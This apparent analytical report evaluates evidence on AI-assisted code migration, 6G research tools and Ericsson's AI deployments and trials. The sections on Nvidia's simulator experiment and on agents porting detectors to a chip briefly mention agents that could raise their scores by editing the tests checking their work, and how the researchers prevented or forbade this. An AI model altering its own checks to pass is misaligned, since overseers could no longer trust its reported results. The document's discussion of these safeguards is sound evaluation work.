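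Mistral then divided the work among agents that planned, wrote, tested and reviewed each module. This produced much better code, but the agents got stuck on difficult bugs after trying a few fixes, and nobody was there to help.

In the version that worked, a human engineer supervised the agents. The team split the program into modules of fewer than about 10,000 lines. For each module, an agent proposed a structure for the new code, and a reservoir engineer reviewed it. After approval, the agents divided the module into small tasks and planned, wrote and tested each one. A human reviewed the results and asked for changes until the code was good enough to merge.

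Mistral admits that the project had favourable conditions. The Fortran program was self-contained, and the team could run it. Mistral expects more difficulty with programs that depend on outside systems, that nobody can run any more, or whose physics nobody wrote down.

### What the case report can show

The report is good evidence that Mistral's engineers can organize such a project and that the supervised method can work on a difficult program. Its account of the two failed attempts makes it more believable, since a pure advertisement would not have included them. That account could also save another company some weeks of work.

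Mistral's case report is much weaker evidence that the method saves time or money. Mistral does not report the hours its engineers and the operator's staff spent, the cost, the number of faults found later or the speed of the new program. There was no comparison group. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar modules to two teams, one with Mistral's agents and one with ordinary coding tools, and count the hours until each module passed the same tests. Without such a comparison, a reader can't tell how much of the success came from the agents and how much from good engineers with good parity tests.

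The three attempts are also hard to compare fairly, because the team knew the program better by the third. Suppliers choose which projects to describe, so if Mistral had ten such projects and two went well, readers would most likely hear about one of those two.

Other teams that moved scientific programs out of Fortran arrived at similar methods, which gives those methods some independent support. *Structuring agentic AI for HPC code modernization* (2026) describes an agent that failed when it had to translate a whole program at once. It often confused Fortran's numbering of lists, which starts at 1, with C++'s, which starts at 0. The translation succeeded only after the team built a strict framework for the agent to work in. For the plasma physics program in *ORB5X* (2026), the team ran the Fortran and C++ versions on the same input and kept a change only if it reduced the differences between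 their results, or if it left the differences unchanged and made the next step possible.

### How a parity test can pass by luck

*ForTress* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of an error that passes most tests. Fortran's ANINT function rounds to the nearest whole number and rounds halves away from zero, so 2.5 becomes 3. The obvious Python equivalent rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2. Both return 2 for 2.25 and for 1.5, so a parity test with only these two inputs passes despite the error. In a program that calculates the properties of materials, the wrong rounding changed three results from −4 to 4.

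Better models still make this mistake. Dai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to translate 50 pieces of code that contained this function or a closely related one, and it got an average of 34.5 wrong. The older Opus 4.6 got 46.5 wrong.

Their remedy is to have a model write general translation rules, which ordinary software then applies the same way every time. For many of the rules, a proof checker confirms that the old and new code agree for all inputs that meet the stated conditions. The proofs don't account for a computer's rounding errors, so tests are still necessary. The team used this method to translate about 106,000 lines from 15 scientific programs, and the new code's results matched the original's to the last bit on all 17 test sets. Using the model cost $960, compared with $1,721 for direct translation, because the rules could be reused.

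Direct translation also did well in this experiment. Opus 5.5 matched the original on 13 of the 17 test sets when the software returned every mismatch and allowed unlimited retries. That is far better than the result in *SWE Refactor Bench*, and one likely reason is that Dai and colleagues gave the model exact feedback from the original program. Their measure also did not require the new code to have a modern structure.

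Two of the four failures occurred because the old Fortran programs read memory before storing anything there. Their results could therefore depend on whatever the memory happened to contain, and the model could not match them. All the results agreed only after the researchers filled the memory with zeros in both versions. Someone who tests old code for parity should first run the old program twice and check that the results match.

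### Google and Danfoss

Google's report on its own migrations has more figures than Mistral's but concerns an easier task. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how three developers changed identification numbers from 32 to 64 bits. A 32-bit number can't go above about 2.1 billion, so a growing service eventually runs out of new numbers. The developers had to find and change every place in Google's code that used such a number, but the code stayed in the same language.

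In twelve months they completed 39 of these migrations with 595 code changes. The model generated 36% of the changes without any human edits and another 38% that a developer then had to edit. Developers wrote the remaining 26% themselves. Google emphasizes the 74% that its model generated, which includes the edited changes. Even the unedited changes had to compile, pass the existing tests and get the approval of the team that owned the code.

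The developers estimated that the system had halved the time they needed. They did not measure their hours or use a control group, and they had helped to develop the system. The saving is plausible, because an earlier migration of the same kind had taken about two years by hand, but 50% is an informed guess. The model did worse on Dart, one of Google's less common languages, because its training data contained too little of it. A company with its own language could face the same problem.

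The Danish manufacturer Danfoss has a project more like Ericsson's. In *Automated Code Translation using an Engineering-Driven Pipeline Approach of Language Models*, Bruneel, Löwe and colleagues describe a plan to move five million lines of code from Delphi, a language few programmers still learn, to C#. They estimate that doing this manually would take 3,700 person-months. That is only about 1,350 lines per person per month, which shows how much of a migration is understanding and testing the code. With so much work involved, even a modest saving would be worth a lot.

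Bruneel and colleagues' software splits the old code into complete functions and classes and creates an empty outline of the new program. An agent translates each piece, and the software inserts the result into the outline. Other agents write tests for the old piece and matching tests for the new one. If the code does not compile, another agent repairs the errors. The team found that writing the tests was harder than translating the code, which is a serious problem for old systems because a bad translation can pass bad tests. They call the first results promising but published no measurements, and the project was still at an early stage in late 2025. It therefore shows little beyond a large manufacturer's serious interest in the idea.

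### Where base-station code differs

Neither Ericsson nor Mistral has said that their project uses the method from the Fortran case. If they tried it on base-station code, several of the favourable conditions might be missing.

The Fortran program could run by itself, but a base station exchanges messages with phones, neighbouring base stations and the core network, so a parity test needs simulators for all of them. Adding routines that save data, as Mistral did, could also slow the code on Ericsson's own chips enough to change its behaviour.

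The order of events can matter too. Suppose a phone requests a move to another cell and the user ends the call a millisecond later. The old program might always handle the request first, while a new one running on several processors might sometimes handle the end of the call first. Both orders could be acceptable, or one could leave a channel reserved for a call that no longer exists. A test that sends one message at a time would not detect this fault, and a test that requires identical output might reject a correct program.

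Mistral's documentation method relied on a tree of routines that call each other. Message-passing programs, such as those written in Erlang, do not fit such a tree because a message can arrive from almost anywhere. The agents would need a different map of the program, perhaps one built from recorded messages.

Ericsson may also have some advantages over the energy operator. A company that sells base stations must already have simulators and large collections of tests, whereas the Fortran program had none. Public 3GPP standards define many of the messages, so engineers can sometimes check the new code against the standard instead of the old program. Some old network software, such as management software or tools that engineers use in the office, may also be as easy to run and test as the reservoir simulator. The kind of code could therefore affect the result more than the choice of model.

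## AI-assisted 6G research

AI's contribution is often harder to check in 6G research than in translating old code, although this varies a lot from task to task. Engineers who translate code can run the old program to find out what the new one should do, but 6G researchers usually have no such reference because the system they are designing does not exist yet.

### A research tool or a part of the network

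Press coverage often conflates the AI-assisted research named in the February announcement with Ericsson's work with other partners to build AI into 6G networks. At the 2026 Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, Ericsson and Intel presented joint work on processors for AI in radio and core networks. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog also lists Ericsson, Nokia, Cisco and several operators among the companies that Nvidia has brought together to build "AI-native" 6G platforms.

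AI-native networks and AI-assisted research would use AI differently for channel estimation, which means working out how reflections have distorted a phone's signal. In an AI-native network, a small neural network might do this in every base station, thousands of times a second. In AI-assisted research, a language model might write ten ordinary estimation programs for a researcher to test. The researcher would keep the best one, so the other nine could be wrong without harming any network.

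Academic surveys can add to confusion about AI-assisted research by leaving it out of their categories. *Wireless large AI model* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides its subject into AI that manages the network and networks that support AI. Neither category includes a model that helps a researcher write a simulator.

### The 3GPP timetable

3GPP develops 6G in two phases. In the study phase, companies compare possible techniques and record the results in technical reports. They then write the specifications. According to *6G as It Is Actually Being Built* (2026), 3GPP makes decisions only when there is "no sustained objection", so a company needs evidence acceptable to its competitors.

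The dates in the table come from that paper, Qualcomm (2026), Lipford's *June 3GPP meetings mark beginning of 6G era for public safety* (2026), and Ericsson's *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions*. The last column is an interpretation of what the dates mean for a supplier.

| Date | Milestone | What a supplier needs by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2027 | Approval of the scope of 6G radio | Evidence for the features it wants included |
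| June 2027 | End of the radio interface study | Simulations that compare its techniques with others |
| June 2028 | Architecture freeze | A design for how the parts of the network connect |
| September 2028 | Physical-layer freeze | Exact details of the radio signals |
| December 2028 | Protocol freeze | Message sequences and error handling |
| March 2029 | Freeze of the message formats | Corrections found by building and testing |
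| 2030 | First commercial systems, as Ericsson expects | Finished products |

By June 2026, 3GPP had already settled some of the largest questions in 6G's design. It had chosen the basic waveforms (the shapes of the radio signals), decided to reuse most of 5G's error-correcting codes and kept a frame structure very similar to 5G's. A much better waveform discovered by an AI system in 2027 would almost certainly come too late for the first version of 6G.

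Lipford reports that the physical-layer study was only about 39% complete in June, so much remains open. Ericsson wants base stations to send certain signals less often, so that they can switch off parts of their equipment when a cell is empty. But phones use these signals to find the network, and simulation is a good way to work out how long the gaps can be before phones take too long to connect.

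The study phase ends sixteen months after Ericsson and Mistral announced their partnership. A custom model that takes a year to become useful would come too late for most of that phase, but it could still help write specifications, build prototypes and develop products.

### Reading and revising standards

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted 59,258 pages in the 3GPP standards release that introduced 4G and 195,752 in a recent 5G release. In *Can Large Language Models Automate the Refinement of Cellular Network Specifications?*, they tested whether language models could find mistakes in the standards, using 3GPP's archive of more than 200,000 approved change requests. Each request contains the old text, the new text and the reason for the change.

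In an invented example, a clause requires a phone to ignore any message that fails a security check but does not limit how long the phone should wait for a valid one. An attacker could therefore keep the phone waiting. The model receives only the old clause and must identify the problem. A second language model then compares its answer with the reason experts gave in the change request.

The test had 200 security-related cases. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model, found the weakness in just over 127 of them (about 64%) within five attempts. The researchers also trained an open-weight model with only eight billion parameters on change requests and standards. This model beat the much larger GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 at finding weaknesses. The result supports custom training, though all these models are now old.

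The 64% is a poor guide to false alarms, because every passage in the test contained a real weakness. If a model made five suggestions for each of the 195,752 pages, experts would have nearly a million suggestions to read. Dong and colleagues' trained model identified all 30 known attacks they tried it on, but they concluded that it would need better calibration before anyone relied on it for active standards. It also needed to be given all the relevant clauses. 6G has no comparable archive of corrections yet, although it reuses enough of 5G that some old mistakes may well return.

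### Designing algorithms in a simulator

Nvidia ran the most informative experiment on 6G-style research. In *The AI Telco Engineer*, Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues (2026) had agents write radio algorithms and test them in Sionna, an open-source simulator. In each round, a coordinating model proposed five ideas and gave each one to four agents, which had 20 minutes to write and improve a program. The coordinator then read summaries of the results and proposed new ideas. The ten rounds used 200 agents in total. The agents could run the scoring program but not edit it, so they could not raise their scores by changing the test.

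One task was link adaptation, or deciding how much data to pack into each transmission. Too much makes transmissions fail, and too little wastes capacity. The sender has no information about signal quality except whether earlier transmissions arrived. The conventional method raises its estimate a little after each success and lowers it by more after each failure. To keep failures at 10%, the decrease has to be nine times the increase, so that nine successes and one failure cancel out.

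The best program by GPT-5.4 instead keeps a probability for every possible level of signal quality, updates these probabilities after each success or failure, and then applies a correction like the conventional method's. It achieved 3.54 bits per second per hertz, 3.4% more than the conventional method's 3.42. The best program by GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model, achieved 3.40, 0.6% less than the conventional method.

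The comparison was fair in two respects. The researchers had tuned the conventional method, and they tested all the programs on 50 simulated journeys that they had not used to choose the programs. But each journey lasted only 1.5 seconds, for a total of 75 seconds, and all of them took place in the same model of Munich. The team ran the experiment only once with each language model, so nobody knows how much the gain would vary between runs.

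The agents easily beat a simple method for channel estimation. When they also received statistics about the radio channel, they only matched the best conventional method, and their programs were variants of it. Aït Aoudia and colleagues suggest that the agents may lack creativity, but add that the tasks may have left little room for improvement. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that newer models have solved open problems in mathematics, so this limitation may already be out of date.

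The results are also encouraging for a company that wants to run an open-weight model itself. Without the channel statistics, GPT-OSS produced a better estimator than GPT-5.4, even though far more of its programs crashed. This may be because GPT-5.4 responded more slowly and completed about 22.5% fewer steps in the time allowed. A weaker model can compensate by making more attempts, as long as a program can score each one. Many wireless problems allow this because the goal is to maximize one number, and *WARA* (2026) automates research on such problems.

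### Prototype software

A promising algorithm still has to be built into a working network. *SWE-Bench 5G* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 210 real bugs from three open-source 5G core network programs. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 30%, GPT-4.1 fixed 20%, and two other models fixed 10% each, although all four correctly diagnosed more than 91% of the bugs. ZTE's researchers found a similar gap between diagnosing and repairing network faults.

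Some of the failures were due to the test itself. To change a file, an agent had to quote the old lines exactly, including the spaces, and Claude failed at this on 35 bugs. For 142 of the 210 bugs, the test searched the code for an expected piece of text instead of running the repaired function. One bug crashed the program when a base station's identifier was missing, and a fix passed only if the code contained `GNbId != nil`. A correct fix written another way would have failed, and a useless one containing that text could have passed. The models are also more than a year old, so 30% is a poor estimate of what agents can do now.

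Chen and colleagues also gave Claude a short summary of the relevant 3GPP rules for 50 of the bugs. Claude fixed 15 with the summaries and 12 without them. All three extra fixes were for bugs where the standard determines the right behaviour, such as whether a field is optional. The summaries did not help with bugs that needed only ordinary careful programming. Three bugs are too few to show how large the benefit is, but it makes sense that the summaries would help where the fix depends on the standard.

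Open-source code on a server is also much easier to work with than a baseband chip. *Toward Agentic AI for the 6G Physical Layer* (Mittag, Brechtel and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that took radio detectors discovered by another AI system and implemented them on a commercial chip. The agent wrote some of the code in assembly language, the chip's low-level instructions, to make the detectors faster, then tested them on the chip. It could consult a collection of measured facts about the hardware, because a design that works on a large graphics processor may not fit in the chip's memory.

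The detectors were for OTFS, a waveform that 3GPP did not choose for the first version of 6G, so the work demonstrates the method but is not a step towards a product for 2030. The agent had instructions never to edit the programs that checked its work. Nvidia's arrangement is safer because it made such edits impossible.

*GENESIS* (2026) sets a similarly demanding standard for software that agents write for radio access networks, which has to work on real radio equipment, not just pass a set of tests. Testing on equipment would catch timing faults that a simulator leaves out, but each test takes longer and needs a laboratory.

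### Analysing measurements

Agents can also operate laboratory instruments. A vector network analyser sends a known signal into a component, such as an antenna, and measures how much comes back at each frequency. Engineers usually operate it by hand or write a script for each experiment. *RF Instrument Agent (RFIA)* (Li and Fan, 2026) presents an agent that operates the analyser from instructions in ordinary language. A researcher might ask it to find the frequency at which an antenna reflects least, then measure again around that frequency in finer steps.

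Li and Fan tested the agent on a commercial analyser with 16 tasks, including changing settings and collecting and analysing data. They found it reliable both with a model of about 230 billion parameters and with a 27-billion-parameter model that a company could easily run on its own machines. But 16 tasks are very few, and an agent that fails 17% of the time would still pass all of them about one time in twenty.

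### Checking a simulator against a known answer

When a researcher asks an agent for a program that simulates a radio link, an easy way to check the program is to start with a case that has an exact solution. In BPSK, the simplest digital signal, the transmitter sends +√E for a 1 and −√E for a 0, where E is the energy per bit. The channel adds random noise with variance N/2, where N is the noise density. The receiver reads a positive result as a 1.

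The receiver makes an error when the noise pushes the signal past zero. Q(x) is the probability that a normally distributed random number is more than x standard deviations above its mean. The noise has to exceed √E, and its standard deviation is √(N/2), so the error rate is:

error rate = Q(√E / √(N/2)) = Q(√(2E/N))

With E = 4 and N = 1, this gives Q(2.83), or about 0.0023. Here is a correct simulator in Python:

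```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng()
bits = rng.integers(0, 2, 100_000)
sent = np.where(bits == 1, 2.0, -2.0)
received = sent + rng.normal(0, np.sqrt(0.5), 100_000)
errors = np.sum((received > 0) != (bits == 1))
```

It should count about 234 errors, give or take 15. The 15 is one standard deviation, so about two thirds of runs will give between 219 and 249. Plausible mistakes change the count as follows:

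| Program | Expected errors |
| --- | --- |
| Correct | 234 |
| Uses N as the variance of the noise, not N/2 | 2,275 |
| Treats the 4 as decibels | 1,250 |
| Halves the variance twice | 3 |
| Has a small fault that adds 5% more errors | 246 |

The check catches the three large mistakes immediately. Halving the variance twice is the most dangerous in research because it makes a new design look much better than it is. Confusing units is a realistic mistake for a language model. *WirelessBench* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classified 23% of the errors in its tests as catastrophic, a category that includes confusing decibels (a ratio) with dBm (an absolute power).

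A count of 246 errors is within the normal range, so the 5% fault passes unnoticed. With ten million bits, a correct program should count about 23,389 errors, give or take 153. The fault would add about 1,170, too many to be due to chance. A 5% fault matters in this field because a 3.4% gain is worth publishing.

### When there is no known answer

The formula works because the example leaves out almost everything that makes radio difficult to model. A realistic 6G simulation includes reflections, moving phones, dozens of antennas, interference from other cells and error-correcting codes. No known exact formula covers all of these together, which is largely why researchers need simulators.

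Researchers can still check parts of it. They can switch off the reflections and the coding and see whether the program returns to 234 errors. They can also simulate a known 5G design and compare the result with published ones. Aït Aoudia and colleagues compared each channel estimator with a receiver that knows the channel perfectly. If an estimator appears clearly better than that receiver, there is probably a bug.

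A program can pass all these checks and still produce misleading results. Suppose the agent's new receiver reads the exact noise strength from the simulator, while the conventional receiver must estimate it. The new design would perform better partly because it has information that no real receiver gets. *Exploiting LLM Agents for Trustworthy AutoResearch in Wireless Communications* (2026) warns that subtle differences in such information, channel assumptions or the choice of metric can change a study's conclusions. It also predicts that agents will help with this problem by recording assumptions and repeating other people's experiments.

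3GPP's procedure provides another check, since a competitor can run its own simulation of a proposed technique and object if the results differ. But this takes months and depends on someone having a reason to do it.

### More ideas than anyone can test

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, suggests that checking ideas is becoming a problem across science. Those who saved time with AI saved nearly seven hours a week on average and put most of it back into research. But about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses.

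Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

The survey is not about telecoms, and it relies on the scientists' own estimates. Hall notes that recruitment through online panels may have attracted frequent AI users. Google sells AI, though it had little reason to invent a bottleneck. How far the finding applies to 6G probably depends on the task. Codreanu contrasts mathematical proofs, which a computer can check, with predictions about proteins, which need laboratory tests. Radio research falls between them, because a simulator can score an algorithm in minutes but a test on real equipment takes much longer.

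A laboratory that tested two new designs a week on real radios would test about 60 between early December 2026 and the end of the radio study in June 2027. One run of Nvidia's system makes 200 attempts in a few hours. The laboratory could not test most of those ideas before the study ends, so it would need simulation that reliably picks out the best few. For the current phase of 6G, Ericsson might therefore gain more from agents that build test software and prepare measurements than from agents that propose new algorithms.

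## Trials inside Ericsson and in live networks

Ericsson's researchers tested language models on their own engineering work before the Mistral agreement, and Ericsson has since put other kinds of AI into operators' live networks. No published source appears to tie any of these results to the agreement. The results are still useful because they come from Ericsson's own code, staff and customers, and one of the early studies used Mistral's models.

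### Test code written by Mistral's models

The closest published precedent for the partnership is *Test code generation at Ericsson using Program Analysis Augmented Fine Tuned LLMs* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used two open-weight Mistral models, Mixtral 8x7B and the larger Mixtral 8x22B, because the models were fairly large and Ericsson's legal experts were happy with the licence. Anyone could download the models, so the researchers didn't need to contact Mistral to use them.

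The models had to turn a test step written in English, such as "connect to network element", into Java code that carries it out. The tests check whether parts of a telecom product work together. The repository had thousands of these code blocks, which averaged 10.5 lines each. The blocks could call tens of thousands of methods (Java's term for functions) in more than 10,000 classes.

When the model got only the English sentence, it called methods that did not exist in Ericsson's code. For "add network element to field", it might call `add` when the actual method was `append`. Such code does not compile, and the researchers thought it too poor to score.

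They then added two kinds of information to the prompt. The first was a list of the methods that each test could call, which ordinary software compiled by analysing the repository. This gave the model real names to choose from. The second was the code of the two existing tests with the most similar descriptions, which a search program found. These examples showed the model conventions that weren't in the list, such as Ericsson's rule that every test step must log its beginning and end.

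Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the smaller model on finished tests. They used LoRA with a rank of 256. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, this trains an eighth as many parameters as a full update.

They scored the results by comparing the methods in the generated code with those in the developer's original:

F1 = 2 × matches / (2 × matches + wrong methods + missing methods)

If the original calls five methods and the model's version calls four, three of them correct, then one is wrong, two are missing, and F1 is 6/9, or 0.67. The smaller model averaged 0.55 before fine-tuning and 0.63 after. The larger model, about three times the size, averaged 0.66 without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore gave the smaller model most of the benefit of the larger one, and the smaller model is cheaper to run for thousands of developers.

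The size of the benefit is uncertain. Krishna and colleagues do not report how many tests they scored, and the results varied a lot from test to test. If there were 100 tests, each average would have a standard error of 0.03, so the trained small model and the large one could easily be equally good. They also give no separate scores for the list of methods and the similar examples, so readers can't tell which helped more.

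F1 also ignores the logic of the code. Here is an invented example:

```java
TestBegin("Check that power is enabled");
String status = PowerHelper.readStatus(device);
assertEquals(status, status);
TestEnd();
```

This test compares `status` with itself instead of with "ENABLED", so it passes even when the power is off. Its F1 is still a perfect 1 because it calls exactly the right methods. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that F1 doesn't measure logic, but argue that a developer can easily correct code that calls the right methods. They found that the models did worst on tests with several conditions and with Ericsson's own error types, which the models often left out even when the prompt listed them.

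A small group of users liked the tool, but the researchers did not measure whether it saved time. They suggested continued pretraining on the company's code as a next step, which Mistral now sells as a service through Forge. The study supports giving a model a company's own code as context. It is weaker evidence for training a model on that code today, because a current agent can search the repository and compile its own work, which would catch most invented methods.

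### Code review with older models

Before a code change goes into a product, another developer normally reads it and comments on possible problems. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) describes a tool that Ramesh, Bose and colleagues built to do part of this work. The tool fetches a change from Gerrit, the review system Ericsson's developers use, and finds the lines that differ. A parser then finds the whole Java method around those lines. The tool asks a language model for a short review of the method and shows the response in a web page or the developer's editor.

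The surrounding method matters because a changed line often makes no sense alone. For example, a developer might add a line that divides traffic by the number of active cells. A model given the whole method can check whether an earlier line rules out zero. But the model isn't given other methods, so it may raise a false alarm if one of them rules out zero.

In the first test, eight experienced developers commented on the model's reviews of ten pieces of Ericsson code. By the paper's count, 6 comments were positive, 8 neutral and 10 negative. Developers liked suggestions for clearer variable names. They disliked reviews that were irrelevant, too long or wrong, for example about a variable's type.

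Nine developers then used the tool in their daily work for fifteen days. Four said it saved them time. Two used it regularly, five used it sometimes and two tried it once. The most common complaint about unsatisfactory reviews was that they merely explained the code.

Even if the nine people were a random sample, the share of all Ericsson developers who would say the same as these four could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%. People are also poor at estimating how much time they save, and nobody timed these nine. A survey this small is good for finding out what annoys users, but it can't show whether the tool makes a department faster.

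The researchers also asked which of four models wrote the best reviews. According to the text, nine experts made four comparisons each, or 36 in total, but the table shows only 22 votes, and the paper does not explain the difference. Ramesh and colleagues concluded that Code Llama 13B seemed best. It won all three of its match-ups, but each by only one vote. Code Llama 13B and Llama 2 13B each got 7 of 11 votes overall, so the table gives little reason to prefer one to the other.

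All four models came from Meta's Llama family and date from 2023. They are tiny and weak by current standards, so their lukewarm reception is very weak evidence of what Ericsson could get from Mistral today. Ramesh and colleagues also wrote that security concerns prevented them from using an outside "black box" tool, which is still a reason to want models that run on Ericsson's own machines. Mistral offers such models.

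### A better result in 2026

A newer Ericsson study had much better results. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) summarizes the study, in which Laiq and colleagues (2026) used four agents that each looked at one aspect of code quality. Developers rated 96% of the agents' 206 findings as correct, and 69% of the correct ones as important enough to fix. That comes to about 137 useful findings, 61 that were correct but not worth fixing, and 8 that were wrong.

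The two Ericsson studies measured different things, so their results don't show how large the improvement is, but a developer would surely prefer the later tool. The summary does not name the tool's language model or mention Mistral. It also doesn't give the number of faults the agents missed, which matters because a reviewer that reports only the ten most obvious problems in a large program can be right every time and still be of little use.

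Results from other companies also suggest some caution. Developers rejected 56.3% of 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a commercial review tool, in an analysis described in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026). Some comments were false, and others were redundant, outside the scope of the change or at odds with how the project worked. Developers may also be stricter in daily work than in a study, because each comment interrupts them. The paper also cites an analysis of 1.02 million code changes that linked agents with faster decisions in some projects, but not with better reviews.

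### Fault reports and network messages

Ericsson has also used language models to investigate faults. When a customer reports a problem, an engineer may save days by finding an old report about the same cause. *CREST* (2025) describes a system for finding such reports that uses TeleRoBERTa, a small language model Ericsson trained on telecom text. The model helps rank old reports by how well they match the new one, but does not write answers. The researchers chose it over larger models partly because it would fit directly into Ericsson's existing search system. For some jobs, the agents planned with Mistral would have to compete with cheap tools like this.

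In an earlier experiment, described in *Do Large Language Models Dream of Sockets?*, Arkko, Klitte and Dag Lindbo tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could find faults in recorded network messages. In one example, a client sent a web server the nonexistent command "HAE", and the model correctly connected it with the server's error reply. Lindbo later spoke for Ericsson in the Mistral announcement.

For a more systematic test, they invented a simple protocol, wrote 78 messages and had a person judge the model's explanations. The worst methods detected 70–80% of the faults and the best 90–100%. As with test code, good context helped. The best results came from giving GPT-4 either the protocol's specification or examples of normal traffic that ordinary software had already decoded into readable fields.

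Arkko and colleagues called these initial tests and noted that results varied even between runs. An invented protocol with 78 messages is also far simpler than a mobile network. The team got the model to imitate a web server, but found it too unreliable for real service and suggested using it for simulation and quick prototypes.

### Small models in radios

Most of the AI that Ericsson has put into live radio networks is very different from a language model. The best-documented example is a small neural network for link adaptation. It uses recent radio measurements to predict how good the signal will be a moment later and helps choose the data rate.

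The size of the model determines whether this is possible. In a hypothetical example, the network has 10,000 parameters and runs on a processor that does 20 billion operations a second. At two operations per parameter, a prediction takes one microsecond, well within a 500-microsecond slot. Mistral Large 4 needs about 100 billion operations to produce one token, or word fragment, which would take the same processor five seconds.

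| | Small model in a radio or baseband unit | Language-model agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Radio measurements | Requests, alarms, statistics and documents |
| Output | A number, such as a data rate | A plan, an explanation or a command |
| Time per decision | Microseconds | Seconds or longer |
| Typical error | A poor data rate for one transmission | A wrong setting that stays until someone corrects it |

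Ericsson's *Embedding AI in RAN* expects a network to contain many specialized models, from simple ones to deep neural networks, rather than one model for everything. A mistake by a small model usually does little harm, because the phone or base station resends the lost data within milliseconds. A model that consistently chose badly would still slow everyone down, but the problem would quickly appear in the network's error statistics.

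### T-Mobile and the meaning of "up to 15%"

T-Mobile US has run the largest published trials of Ericsson's link adaptation model, using real customers' traffic. *Ericsson AI in RAN* (de Looper) reports that the trials began in the spring of 2025 and grew to include Los Angeles, New York and Salt Lake City. In May 2026, Ericsson (2026) announced that the model had raised spectral efficiency by close to 10% and download speeds by up to 15% compared with the older rule-based method.

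If the 10% figure holds across a network, an operator whose busy cells are full could carry about that much more traffic without buying frequencies or building masts. With traffic growing by 20% a year, that would postpone the next expansion by about six months.

The 15% figure is much less informative, because "up to" gives only the best case. If 95 of 100 cells became 4% faster and the other 5 became 15% faster, the average gain would be under 5%, but "up to 15%" would still be true. A maximum also tends to rise as a supplier adds trials, even if the average stays the same. A month after the T-Mobile announcement, Ericsson claimed in *The RAN gets smarter* (2026) that the whole AI package, which includes other features, increased download speeds by up to 20%.

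Ericsson did not publish how it made the comparison with T-Mobile. Measuring speeds before and after switching on the model could mislead, because traffic changes with seasons and events. A better method would be to switch the model on and off on alternate days in the same cells and report the average and the worst cell. The result also depends on how well Ericsson had tuned the old rules. In Nvidia's simulation, an AI-written program beat a carefully tuned conventional method by only 3.4% on the same kind of task.

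The gain is probably real. Ericsson reports that results from the large trials matched those from earlier trials in smaller areas, which makes a lucky result less likely, and T-Mobile endorsed the announcement. De Looper calls the results vendor figures from a friendly trial, but considers even the lower end of the reported gain worth having.

Other operators have tried the same feature. Orange Spain tested it in Madrid in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Ericsson and Orange Spain complete Europe's first live AI RAN trial*. SoftBank (2026) tested it on its commercial 5G network in Japan and announced in August that it worked. In Australia, Optus reported gains in link adaptation and coverage, according to Blackman's *AI-RAN gets real* (2026). Good results from several operators in different countries strengthen the evidence, but Ericsson took part in these trials, and an operator that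 saw no benefit would have little reason to issue a press release.

*Ericsson says telco-grade AI RAN must deliver measurable gains at scale* (Tomás, 2026) reported in September that around 15 Ericsson customers had AI in the radio network. This number combines live deployments with trials, so it doesn't show how many operators have bought the software. Ericsson has supplied more than 200 live 5G networks, so most of its customers were not yet among the 15. SK Telecom has pointed out that operators with equipment from several suppliers find it hard to extend such features to the whole network.

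Even Ericsson's total gain is unclear. IEEE ComSoc's *Ericsson’s Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* reports that Erik Ekudden, the company's technology chief, spoke in November of about 60,000 network nodes with gains of 20–25%, while the trade publication Light Reading reported around 10% from link adaptation. Both could be right if Ekudden was combining several features. Without a definition of the gain, an operator can't use either figure to predict its own.

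T-Mobile plans another test of AI in the radio network before the end of 2026. *T-Mobile teases world's first AI-RAN test before year-end* (de Looper, 2026) notes that the company has named no supplier, frequency band or target. The result would be easier to judge if T-Mobile set a target before the test.

Ericsson's announcements about these features do not mention Mistral.

### Agents at Vivo in Brazil

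Ericsson's agents for operators work at the slower pace of rApps. On 17 February 2026, two days before the Mistral announcement, Ericsson (2026) launched Agentic rApp as a Service, which runs on Amazon's cloud. A language model translates an engineer's request into instructions, and agents plan and coordinate the work. According to its AWS Marketplace listing, the service's functions include finding anomalies, diagnosing their causes and changing the shape of a cell's coverage.

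Ericsson's white paper *Networks that reason and act* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that handles conflicts between rApps by weighing the operator's goals. For example, if an engineer asks for faster evening downloads in one district, one rApp might propose switching on an extra frequency, while an energy-saving rApp might propose keeping it off. The coordinating agent could allow the extra frequency only from six to ten. The rApps would then make the change through a standard interface called R1.

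Vivo, which has about 103 million connections, was the first operator to test the service. TelecomTV's *Vivo Brazil puts Ericsson’s Agentic rApp as a Service to the test* quotes Elmo Matos, a network director at Vivo, as saying the project "allows us to test different applications of artificial intelligence". Matos mentioned capacity and automation as goals but gave no results, and neither company appears to have published any since. So far, the test shows only that a large operator is interested. The launch announcement credits Amazon's AI capabilities and does not mention Mistral.

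In the announcement, Ericsson says its AI for network optimization makes more than 100 million inferences a day across 11 million cells. An inference is one run of a model, so this is about nine runs per cell per day. A scheduler that makes 2,000 decisions a second makes about 173 million a day in a single cell, so there is much more time to check each decision in network optimization. The 100 million figure describes Ericsson's existing optimization products, not the new agents.

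Ericsson plans to use agents more widely. In June, de Looper (2026) reported in *Ericsson makes AI agents core to its OSS/BSS stack* that the company plans to make them a layer of the software operators use to run their networks and their business. One request could then change both prices and network settings.

### Why a live error costs more

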